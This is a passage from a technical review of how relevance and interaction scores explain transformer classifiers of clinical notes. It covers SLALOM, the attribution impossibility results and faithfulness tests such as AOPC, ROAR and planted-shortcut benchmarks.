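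The design gives firm evidence that these words affect the output, because nothing else in the note changes. But the published figures are averages over thousands of notes. A change in age could raise the predicted risk in notes that mention heart failure and lower it in others, and the average would hide both effects. To detect that interaction, one would have to compare the change's effect in the two groups of notes.

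### The words after "discharge diagnoses"

Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019), in *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, found that section headings had an effect. They trained an LSTM, not a transformer, first to predict neighbouring words in the notes and then to predict a patient's main discharge diagnosis from MIMIC-III records. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words version that averaged word embeddings, ignoring word order.

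They then computed integrated gradients for individual discharge summaries, with a zero baseline and 20 steps. The pretrained model often concentrated on one or a few phrases, even in very long notes. In the published examples, it was consistently most sensitive to the clinically relevant words after "discharge diagnoses". Each summary also named the disease elsewhere, for instance in a statement that the patient had "no family history" of diabetes, but those mentions had little effect. The bag-of-words version responded to key words throughout the note.

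The same disease name got different scores in different places, so context must have affected the scores. The heading is a plausible cause, but this is less certain because Kemp and colleagues did not delete it or move it above the family history, and the list of diagnoses may also differ from other passages in format and position in the note. The word scores don't show the link between heading and disease, so a reader has to infer it by comparing mentions.

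How much word order matters depends on the label. When the models used only the notes, the pretrained model's top prediction for the diagnosis was correct in 66.7% of cases, against 59.1% for the bag-of-words model. For mortality, the bag-of-words model did better, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.383 against 0.353. Signs of a poor prognosis may be spread over many words that are informative in any order, whereas identifying a diagnosis often depends on where the note states it.

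### Scoring pairs and groups

A method can give an interaction its own score instead of dividing it among single words, but the number of possible interactions makes this difficult. A note of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The interaction of a pair can also depend on which of the other 998 tokens are present.

**The Shapley interaction index** averages the pair's interaction over all those contexts. With d words, it is

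I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. The toy has no other words, so the index is simply −4. The index offers no shortcut past the 499,500 pairs. Sampling reduces the number of contexts, but each pair still needs its own runs unless someone chooses a few pairs in advance. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, estimated that even a sampled version would take 1,000 hours for all pairs of 500 features in 1,000 examples, using a small five-layer network.

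**Integrated Hessians**, their own method, applies integrated gradients twice. The first round gives "pneumonia" a score, and the second measures how much "no" contributed to that score. For two different inputs, the result is

Γ_ij = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). In the toy, this derivative is −4 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so the pair gets −1 in each order, or −2 in total. The remaining −2 stays with the single words: "pneumonia" gets a main effect of 2 and "no" gets −1, although "no" alone does not change the logit. All four numbers add up to −1, as completeness requires.

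This method computes the interaction between every pair of words without running the model separately for each pair. One backward pass through a word's gradient gives its interactions with all the others, so a 1,000-token note needs about 1,000 such passes for each point in the double integral. Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero. For these networks, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth function when computing the explanation, without retraining the network.

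Interaction scores for pairs of words helped to explain why one of two models misclassified the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a transformer, rated the sentence positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network rated it negative and had mostly negative interactions, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

**Archipelago** finds groups of words and scores them in separate steps. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) argues that an interaction term is a poor score to show people. "Bad" and "awful" both make a review negative, but their interaction is positive because the second word adds less negativity than it would alone. Archipelago therefore scores a group by its whole effect, which is the output with only that group present minus the output for the baseline. "No pneumonia" gets −1, as a reader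 would expect.

To find groups, Archipelago still tests all pairs, but in only two contexts, with the rest of the note present and with the rest replaced by the baseline. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about a million forward passes. Archipelago then merges interacting pairs that share a word. In "No fever, cough or pneumonia", the pairs of "no" with each finding would become one group. Merging keeps groups from overlapping, but in a long note a chain of shared words could join largely unrelated passages.

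Hierarchical explanations work with phrases or passages. Some start with paragraphs and then examine only the important ones in more detail, which reduces the number of tests. A note with 50 sentences of 20 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens. Testing pairs of sentences first takes 1,225 tests, and if three sentences matter, testing the pairs among their 60 tokens takes another 1,770. However, this approach can miss copied text. If the first stage removes sentences one at a time, a sentence with a duplicate elsewhere will seem unimportant, and the search will never test its words.

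Older methods of this kind, such as contextual decomposition, score phrases directly. According to the comparison in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), contextual decomposition and two of its successors lack completeness, so their phrase scores need not add up to the prediction. Janizek and colleagues say that contextual decomposition is also hard to apply to self-attention.

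Hao and colleagues built a tree from their attribution scores for attention links. In each layer but the last, they discarded links that scored below 40% of the strongest. They started from the token with the highest total score, followed the remaining links down through the layers, and finally connected the tokens to the classification token. They also used the strongest word patterns to attack the model. Adding one pattern to the first sentence of each pair lowered BERT's accuracy at recognising entailment from 82.87% to 0.8%. The attack shows that the patterns affect the model's decisions, but it doesn't test whether the branches of a tree describe how the model combines words.

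**SPEX and ProxySPEX** rely on sparsity, the observation that a few groups of words account for most of a model's output. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the output as a sum with one coefficient per group, called a Fourier transform, and searches for the few large coefficients. Its masks sort all the coefficients into 256 bins and add up those in each bin. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the words in its group. The masks come from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals in a similar way.

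Kang and colleagues' formula implies that SPEX needs about 38,000 model runs to explain a text of 1,000 tokens. They tested it on film reviews and two question-answering tasks. On inputs too long for older interaction methods, SPEX predicted the effect of random masking better than single-word scores did. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX found the double negative. SPEX can fail when many groups of words matter, and more groups may matter in a long discharge summary that supports sixteen codes than in a film review. Explaining one code at a time should reduce this problem.

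Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ProxySPEX* that large groups with strong effects usually contain smaller groups with strong effects. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, and about 200 coefficients were enough. The tests with words as inputs used passages of 256 to 512 words, none of them clinical.

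| Method | Score for the pair in the toy | Handling of the 499,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −4 | Tests each one, unless someone selects pairs first |
| Integrated Hessians | −1 in each order | Computes all of them by backpropagation |
| Archipelago | −1 for the group | Tests each one in two contexts |
| Hierarchical, scored by removal | −1 for the phrase | Tests only pairs in passages that seem important |
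| SPEX and ProxySPEX | −1, a quarter of the interaction term | Search for a few strong groups from masked copies |

### What a reader gains and loses

Pair scores can reveal effects that cancel each other. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. When both are on, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0, the same as when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a negative interaction score. In a clinical note, such scores could distinguish a disease name that had no effect on the model's output from one whose effect was cancelled by a negation.

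Interactions are much harder to display than token scores. Colours can show 1,000 token scores on the note itself, but not scores for half a million pairs, and even 200 groups make a long list. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow. The signs are also less intuitive. Two mentions of pneumonia have a negative interaction although both support the diagnosis, so a reader could mistake the sign for evidence against the disease. Several of the −1s in the table agree only by coincidence, since the methods measure different quantities.

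A strong interaction can be clinically valid. Liao and colleagues had five medical reviewers judge 130 strong interactions, and they accepted 111 as valid, with eight questionable and eleven invalid. All eleven invalid interactions came from a group of 20 that involved negated or absent findings, such as "no recent travel" increasing the support for Guillain–Barré syndrome. Scores for single findings identified none of the eleven, and scores for pairs identified four. This comparison favours larger groups of findings because the reviewers' sample came from a search that included triples.

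Liao and colleagues also removed suspicious findings to see whether the preferred diagnosis changed. Deleting a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, reduced that diagnosis's lead by 9.50 in one model, but it remained the top choice. In another model, the lead fell by 6.13 and a different diagnosis came first. In a case of inguinal hernia, removing skin findings that had implausible interactions did not change the preferred diagnosis.

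## Can relevance scores be added, compared or read as amounts?

Readers tend to do arithmetic with relevance scores, but this is valid only under certain conditions. For example, if "sepsis" scores 0.6 and "fever" scores 0.3 in a prediction of death in hospital, it doesn't necessarily follow that "sepsis" mattered twice as much.

| Reading | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| "'Sepsis' added 20% of the risk" | The scores add up to the risk itself, starting from a baseline with no risk, and none of them is negative |
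| "'Sepsis' is twice as important as 'fever'" | The ratio stays the same under other reasonable methods and baselines |
| "These five symptoms contributed 1.5 together" | Removing all five lowers the output by 1.5 |
| "'Sepsis' counted for more in patient A than in patient B" | Both notes have the same scale and baseline, and the rest of the note does not affect the score |

An additive model nearly meets these conditions on the logit scale, because each word has the same weight in every note. Other models may meet none of them. In the toy classifier for "no pneumonia", the score for "no" is twice as large as the score for "pneumonia" under Shapley values and four times as large under occlusion.

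The ratio between two scores also depends on the baseline, and negative scores distort percentages. If a note's two words have scores of +3 and −1, the first word's score is 150% of their sum, which is 2.

### Why a transformer is not an additive model

Leemann and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer cannot compute an additive model. They considered texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", k times. An additive model gives such a text the output b + kw, where b is the model's offset and w is the word's weight, so each repetition changes the output by w.

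Now suppose that the transformer has no information about position. Every copy of the word then starts with the same vector, and all the raw attention scores have the same value s. Softmax turns each of them into

eˢ / (k · eˢ) = 1/k

The attention output is the average of k identical value vectors v, which is v again:

Σⱼ (1/k) · v = v

The layer outputs the same vector at every position, and that vector does not depend on the number of copies, k. The same calculation applies to every later layer. The transformer's logit therefore does not depend on k, whereas the additive model's output changes with k unless w is zero.

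The proof also covers several attention heads, decoders, and additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first word. The same arithmetic applies to pooling, because the mean or label-wise attention average of k identical final vectors equals that one vector. The logit of a classifier that averages its final vectors is an exact sum of position scores, w·hᵢ/n. But each score is divided by the note's length n, so adding one word changes all the others.

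Unlike the simplified model, ordinary classifiers have position embeddings, so the copies of a word do not start out identical. BERT also puts a classification token in front of the text. As the number of copies grows, this token's share of the attention shrinks, so a network could in principle use that share to estimate the text's length and scale up its output. Leemann and colleagues treat the classification token as an ordinary word. They argue that, with position embeddings, the feed-forward layers would have to undo the softmax for every possible input, and there are far too many inputs for a network of realistic size to do this. This argument is plausible but is not a proof, so the case for ordinary models rests on experiments.

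Leemann and colleagues created a task that an additive model describes exactly. The texts averaged 15 words from a vocabulary of ten. Each word had a fixed weight, from −1.5 for "worst" to 1.5 for "perfect", and the sum of the weights determined the odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with their usual position embeddings, on this task. On texts that repeated "perfect", the correct logit rises by 1.5 with each copy. A small fully connected network roughly reproduced this increase, but the transformers' outputs barely changed, however many layers they had.

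No fixed weight for "perfect" can fit the outputs of a four-layer BERT model. The model gave both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" a logit of 2.5, so the second word added nothing. It gave "worst" a logit of −2.6 and "worst perfect" 0.0, so the same word in the same position added 2.6.

In the texts that repeated "perfect", SHAP scores were above the word's true weight of 1.5 when the text was short and below it when the text was long. The scores may still have described the transformers correctly, because a nearly constant output is divided among more copies as the text gets longer. But anyone using them to estimate how strongly "perfect" predicts the label in the data would get a different answer for each text length.

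### Two numbers for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose describing each word by two numbers, in a formula called SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log odds model). A word's value v is the logit it would produce alone, and its importance s determines how much it counts beside other words:

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose that in a mortality classifier, "sepsis" has a value of 3 and a softmax weight, exp(s), of 3, while "stable" has a value of −1 and a weight of 1. The logit for the two words together is

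(3 · 3 + 1 · (−1)) / (3 + 1) = 2.0

Adding a word with a value of 0 and a weight of 1 gives

(9 − 1 + 0) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 1.6

The added word is neutral on its own, but it lowers the logit by 0.4 because it takes up a share of the average. In a note with a negative logit, the same word would raise it. Adding a second "sepsis" instead would bring the logit to 17/7, or 2.43, so the second mention adds only 0.43.

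SLALOM approximates transformers better than a linear formula does, but the advantage varies between models. Leemann and colleagues fitted both to their trained models' outputs on new texts similar to the training texts. For a twelve-layer BERT model, the mean squared error was 0.45 with the linear formula and 0.19 with SLALOM. For a two-layer GPT-2 model, the errors were 0.25 and 0.22. Some transformers are thus much closer to additive than others on ordinary inputs.

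The formula also leaves out some interactions between tokens. Its output is a weighted average of the token values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If "no" alone has a logit of 0 and "pneumonia" alone has 3, SLALOM cannot give "no pneumonia" the −1 that the toy classifier gives it. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not cover the meaning of phrases.

### Good rankings with poor amounts

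If scores are amounts, they should predict how removing words changes the output. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from each text and used several explanations to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's, LRP. The linear methods performed similarly, which suggests that they had reached the limit of what one score per word can do. Part of SLALOM's lead may come from its fitting, because the version with the lowest error was fitted to copies of the text with up to five tokens removed, which closely resembles the test. LRP does not learn from deletions.

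SHAP ranked words well despite its larger errors. An insertion test puts words back in order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. On film reviews, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 on this test, where lower is better. On the deletion test, where higher is better, they scored 0.866 and 0.868 for the same reviews. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored higher than SLALOM at deletion, 0.854 to 0.801.

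These tests depend only on how the scores rank the words. Scores of 9, 5 and 1 would get the same result as scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1, although the top word leads by a wide margin only in the first set. A method can therefore pass the tests even if its scores are inaccurate as amounts. Much of the evidence for relevance scores comes from tests of this kind, which support using the scores to choose which words to look at, but not doing calculations with them. The experiments used reviews, so the same methods may not rank the words of a discharge summary equally well.

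### What completeness does not guarantee

Completeness can make scores look like amounts, because they add up to a real difference between two outputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that when a method is complete and linear, a user can learn little from its scores about how the model responds to a change in one input. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

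Imagine a user who wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly, and who decides by looking at the scores. The theorem states that any rule for making this decision satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's rates of correct answers for the two possible behaviours, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Guessing without looking at the scores already reaches the bound, so using the scores cannot guarantee a better result.

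Two functions can give an input the same score but behave differently near it. Let f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 6x − 4x², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 2, so any complete method gives the input a score of 2. But as x increases past 1, f rises and g falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any score and any behaviour near the actual input, there is a model with both. They construct it by changing the function further from the input, towards the baseline.

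The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to contain functions like the ones above. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not. Complete and linear methods still fail when the user asks only about extremely small changes, because their scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the actual input. The plain gradient, which uses no baseline, correctly answers questions about such changes.

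Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A word has only two, present and absent, so the theorem does not directly settle what happens when someone deletes it. For Shapley values, though, a similar result follows from the formula. In a note with two words, the Shapley value φ of "pneumonia" is

φ = ½ · (its effect alone) + ½ · (its effect next to "no")

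If r is the effect of "pneumonia" next to "no", deleting the word from "no pneumonia" changes the classifier's output by −r. The word's relevance score φ is the average of r and the word's effect alone, so any φ can occur with any r, provided the effect alone is 2φ − r. In the toy classifier, the effect alone is 3 and r is −1, so φ is +1. Without knowing how the classifier responds to "pneumonia" alone, a reader can infer nothing about r from φ, not even whether r is positive or negative.

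Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases, because a worst-case theorem does not show that scores mislead about most models. For the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score gave the wrong direction of change in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

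None of these experiments used text. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about specific changes to an input by running the model on the changed input. Testing the deletion of a word this way takes one extra forward pass.

### How far the additive reading holds

Completeness means that, for one note and one baseline, the scores add up exactly to the difference in logits. It is therefore correct to report that, under a given method, the medication list received 1.2 of a total of 2.0. This does not mean that deleting the list would lower the logit by 1.2. With Shapley values, a group's scores are guaranteed to add up to the effect of deleting it only if its words do not interact with words outside it. A transformer will rarely meet this condition exactly, because the softmax in attention makes each word's weight depend on all the others.

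Adding occlusion scores is still a reasonable approximation for a few unrelated words in a long note. If 1,000 words have equal weights in SLALOM, removing two of them hardly changes the shares of the other 998, so their separate effects add up almost exactly to their joint effect.

Adding occlusion scores does not give a good approximation of the effect of removing the tokens together when a note repeats a term. In a note with two mentions of "sepsis" and one of "stable", the scores of the two "sepsis" mentions add up to 0.86, but removing both lowers the logit by 3.43.

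Clinical classifiers may also depend heavily on a few words. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ModernBERT on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether the stay was longer than the median. For 20 test notes, they removed the ten words with the highest LIME scores one after another. Confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two words and changed little after the third or fourth, even though the remaining words had scores well above zero.

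Miok and colleagues warn that long ranked lists can lead readers to over-interpret the lower entries. The experiment supports this warning, although they removed the tenth word only after nine others, so removing it from the intact note could have had a larger effect. Either way, the deletions did not each lower confidence in proportion to the word's score.

### Logits are not risks

Risks are not additive even when the logit is perfectly additive. Suppose an empty note has a logit of −3, which is a risk of 4.7%, and two words each add 2 to the logit. The word added first raises the risk to 27%, an increase of 22 percentage points, and the second raises it to 73%, an increase of 46 points. The words have equal logit scores, so which one gets the larger share of the risk depends only on the order in which they are added.

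A statement such as "this word added 20% of the risk" therefore needs scores calculated on probabilities and a rule for the order in which words are added. Shapley values average over both orders and give each word 34 points. This split is a convention, since neither word raises the risk by 34 points in either order.

How much a given score changes a patient's risk also depends on the starting risk. In an additive model, a logit score of 0.7 doubles the odds for every patient, which raises a risk that would otherwise be 1% to 2%, and one that would otherwise be 50% to 67%.

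Switching from logits to probabilities often preserves the ranking of the words better than the sizes of their scores. The probability always rises with the logit, so if removing "sepsis" lowers the logit more than removing any other word, it also lowers the probability the most. Occlusion therefore ranks the words identically on both scales, although the ratios between scores can change. For gradient times input, the probability score is the logit score multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is the same for all words in a note, but it is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and only 0.0475 when p is 0.95. The same logit score therefore gives a probability score about a fifth as large in the more confident prediction. With Shapley values and integrated gradients, interactions can also change the ranking of the words.

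### Comparing one patient with another

SLALOM shows why scores from different notes are hard to compare even on the logit scale. In this model, removing a word with value v and share α from a note with logit F lowers the logit by

α(v − F) / (1 − α)

Suppose "fever" has a value of 1 and a share of 0.1 in two notes. If the first note's logit is −2, removing "fever" lowers it by 0.33. If the second note's logit is 3, removing "fever" raises it by 0.22. The occlusion scores have opposite signs, despite the same value and share, because the rest of the text differs. The score that Leemann and colleagues use to rank words, v · exp(s), leaves out the logit F, so it does not reflect this difference.

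Studies of structured health records, which consist of codes and test results instead of notes, often make such comparisons. *BiPETE* (2025), on the risk of alcohol and substance use disorder, divides a token's average score among correctly identified patients by its average among correctly identified non-patients. It interprets a ratio above 1 as a contribution towards the disorder. The calculation leaves out tokens whose averages have opposite signs but keeps those whose averages are both negative. Averages of −0.2 and −0.1 give a ratio of 2, so a token that lowers the output in both groups would count as evidence for the disorder. The model's outputs also differ systematically between the two groups, and if the model behaves like SLALOM, that difference alone changes the scores.

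*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) averages each token's scores over all test patients and ranks the tokens, with an adjustment for rare ones. The baseline is a zero vector for most tokens, but for a demographic token such as "male" it is the average of all the tokens in that category. The ranking therefore compares scores measured from different baselines. The paper also fits a line to show how the scores for a laboratory test change from low to high results. This comparison is easier to defend because it stays within one kind of token.

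### Even the order is approximate

Rankings can be unreliable even when scores are read only qualitatively. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. "Complete" describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. In intensive care notes, "intubated" and "ventilator" often occur together, so one classifier may depend mostly on the first word and a retrained copy on the second. A reader can reasonably treat both words as worth examining,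 but should not put much weight on which one ranks higher.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, applied integrated gradients to BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. They calculated the scores on the predicted probability and warn that the values "should not be interpreted as clinical effect sizes". They add that a word's score can change with its position and the words around it. Their caution was justified, because masking the words highlighted for their main model had weak effects or the opposite of the expected ones.

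Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked language models to classify patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes, using short texts made from a table of patient data. For one patient, they compared token scores on the log-odds scale under two prompts, one of which added that a missed case and a false alarm were equally costly. Under that prompt, the scores of several tokens, including "148" (a glucose value), moved from supporting high risk towards supporting low risk, although the patient's data had not changed.

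A reader who took the score of the token "148" as the effect of this patient's glucose would therefore get a different effect from each prompt. Liu and colleagues call the comparison "an illustrative attribution analysis rather than a population-level statistical test". They base their conclusions about costs mainly on how the models' outputs and internal vectors changed across 768 patients when the prompt stated different costs.

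## How are relevance scores tested, and how do they fare on clinical classifiers?

In a linear model, a word's true contribution is its weight times its value, so anyone can check a relevance score against it. A transformer has no such reference value, so researchers test the scores indirectly, mostly by changing the note and comparing the model's response with what the scores predict. Sarpong and Commey point out that the tests in use are not equivalent. One checks only for completeness, so methods designed to have that property pass it automatically.

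### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language tasks, defined two widely used tests. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlights are right, deleting them should lower the probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should lower it little (low sufficiency).

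Suppose an additive model outputs 1.0 for a four-word note, with 0.4 from "intubated", 0.3 from "sepsis", 0.2 from "fever" and 0.1 from "cough". If the first two words are highlighted, deleting them lowers the output to 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Keeping only those two words gives an output of 0.7, so sufficiency is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3.

These values depend on how many words someone chooses to highlight. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids the choice by deleting all N words one after another, in order of their scores, and averaging the drop in output:

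AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without the top i words) ]

In the example, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the AOPC is their average, 0.75. Deleting tokens from the lowest score up gives drops of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and their average, 0.50, is the AOPC version of sufficiency. For long texts, DeYoung and colleagues delete tokens in five steps, from the top 1% to the top 50%. AOPC depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes.

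On all five tasks where DeYoung and colleagues used a BERT model, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients or attention. For film reviews, the values were 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, against 0.058 for random scores. On another task, which used articles about clinical trials and a recurrent network, attention matched the evidence that people had marked far better than the other methods did, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. The classifier was weak, with an F1 of 0.429, so this is a poor test of attention in general, but it does show that plausibility and measured faithfulness can differ widely.

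### Why 0.75 can be a perfect score

The four numbers in the example come from *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024). The model is linear and the relevance scores are exactly right, yet they reach only 0.75. In a second linear model, one word contributes 0.7 of the output, two others contribute 0.2 and 0.1, and the fourth contributes nothing. The correct scores for this model reach 0.90, which is higher only because the output depends on fewer words.

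Interactions between words also change the limits. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if at least one of two mentions of pneumonia is present, and 0.3 if at least one of two mentions of sepsis is present. No deletion order can score above 0.60 on this model, because the first deletion never has any effect. If the model instead adds 0.7 only when both words of "heart failure" are present, and 0.3 only when both words of "septic shock" are present, the best order scores 0.925.

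Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the measure by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can reach for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaled to each model's range, an AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for the first linear model (range 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.64 for the second (range 0.35 to 0.90).

The limits varied just as much in practice. On short customer reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be high for the first and low for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared AOPC across models without correcting for these differences. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations. On a news task, model rankings by comprehensiveness before and after normalising had a Kendall's τ of only 0.25.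 Rankings of attribution methods within one model changed little, with τ between 0.81 and 0.99.

Raw AOPC is therefore reasonable for choosing an attribution method for one classifier, but not for showing that one classifier is easier to explain than another. According to Edin and colleagues, this limit applies even when the classifiers are copies of the same model trained from different random seeds.

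Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, which is impossible beyond about a dozen words. An approximate search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 2,000-token discharge summary would take at least two and a half hours.

### A note with holes in it

The main objection to deletion tests is that they run the model on texts unlike any in its training data. When deleting a word lowers the predicted probability, the cause may be the loss of that word or the strangeness of the remaining text. Such text is a problem because training never determined how the model should respond to it, not because it reads awkwardly to a person.

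*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. An ordinary classifier fails the second condition whenever a test deletes words, because it was not trained on such inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also argues for using test inputs that resemble the model's training inputs, but its reason is that an explanation should mean what people take it to mean.

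A developer can also exploit the gap. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a component that detects whether an input is a whole text or an altered copy, and changes the model's output only for altered copies. On the articles about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.2. Without the added component, LIME scores reached 0.16. Few developers would cheat like this, but an ordinary model could respond oddly to altered texts by accident.

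Miok and colleagues wrote a short synthetic note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 broken copies by masking random sets of its words. LIME fits its formula to a classifier's outputs on copies like these. The team's length-of-stay classifier gave 86 of the copies a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including 0.778 for one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes".

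The example is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. Miok and colleagues do not report the probability for the intact note, so we cannot tell whether the values for the broken copies were surprisingly high. The intact note was also unlike the model's training data, which consisted of kidney-stone patients' discharge summaries that were hundreds of tokens long or more. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of the holes from that of an unfamiliar kind of note.

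One solution is to make masked text familiar to the model by training on it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes models on a mixture of whole and randomly masked texts. A model that receives only masks should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse, which is direct evidence that they respond badly to masked input. Models trained on the mixture passed this check and lost no accuracy on whole texts, although they needed roughly twice as many rounds of training. This method requires control over training, so it does not help with a classifier that a hospital already uses.

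### Retraining on discharge summaries

ROAR (remove and retrain) tests relevance scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens in every text of the dataset, training a new model on the remaining text after each round of masking, and measuring its accuracy. If the scores identify important tokens, masking those tokens should lower accuracy more than masking random ones.

Repeated information can defeat this test. If "diabetes" appears twice in a summary and the scores highlight only one mention, the retrained model can use the other. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after every round of masking. Their test masks 10% more of the tokens each time, and they summarise the results as

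score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with every token masked)

A score of 0% means that the method did no better than random masking. The experiments used an LSTM and RoBERTa on eight tasks, including the MIMIC-III diabetes and anaemia tasks that Jain and Wallace used. They could show that gradients were faithful on the diabetes task only by using the recomputed scores.

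| Relevance score | LSTM, diabetes | RoBERTa, diabetes | LSTM, anaemia | RoBERTa, anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 66.5% | not tested | 7.6% | not tested |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 57.4% | 57.9% | 1.0% | 18.2% |
| Gradient times input | 33.7% | 53.4% | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.4% | 26.1% | 4.9% | 12.5% |

Integrated gradients, which takes the most computation of the four methods, came last for diabetes in both models. But the 95% intervals are wide. For RoBERTa on diabetes, they run from 38 to 72% for the gradient and from 1 to 38% for integrated gradients. For anaemia, the differences between methods could be due to chance. RoBERTa also processed only the first 512 tokens of summaries that average more than 2,000.

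The larger difference was between the two labels, as the same methods on the same kind of note did far better for diabetes than for anaemia. Jain and Wallace had suspected that a few words almost determine the diabetes label. If so, scores that identify those words would do well in such a test.

Retraining has its own flaws. It never tests the original model on masked text, so the result applies to an architecture and a task rather than to the particular classifier whose highlights a clinician sees. The masks can also reveal the label. If "insulin" supports the diabetes code, the procedure masks it in summaries of diabetic patients and may leave it in the others. A new model can then learn that a visible "insulin" means no diabetes. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

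### Planting words that must matter

A third approach tests scores on models for which the tokens that determine the label are known in advance. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up tokens in part of the training data. In the simplest version, a single planted token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on two tokens appearing together, or on their order. On new texts with planted tokens, models trained on the planted data were right almost 100% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The first group must therefore have used the planted tokens.

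If the shortcut has k tokens, the test counts how many of them are among the k highest scores:

precision = (planted tokens among the top k) / k

A method that ranks one token of a planted pair first and the other twentieth scores 0.5. The paper also reports the rank of the lowest-ranked planted token, which here would be 20.

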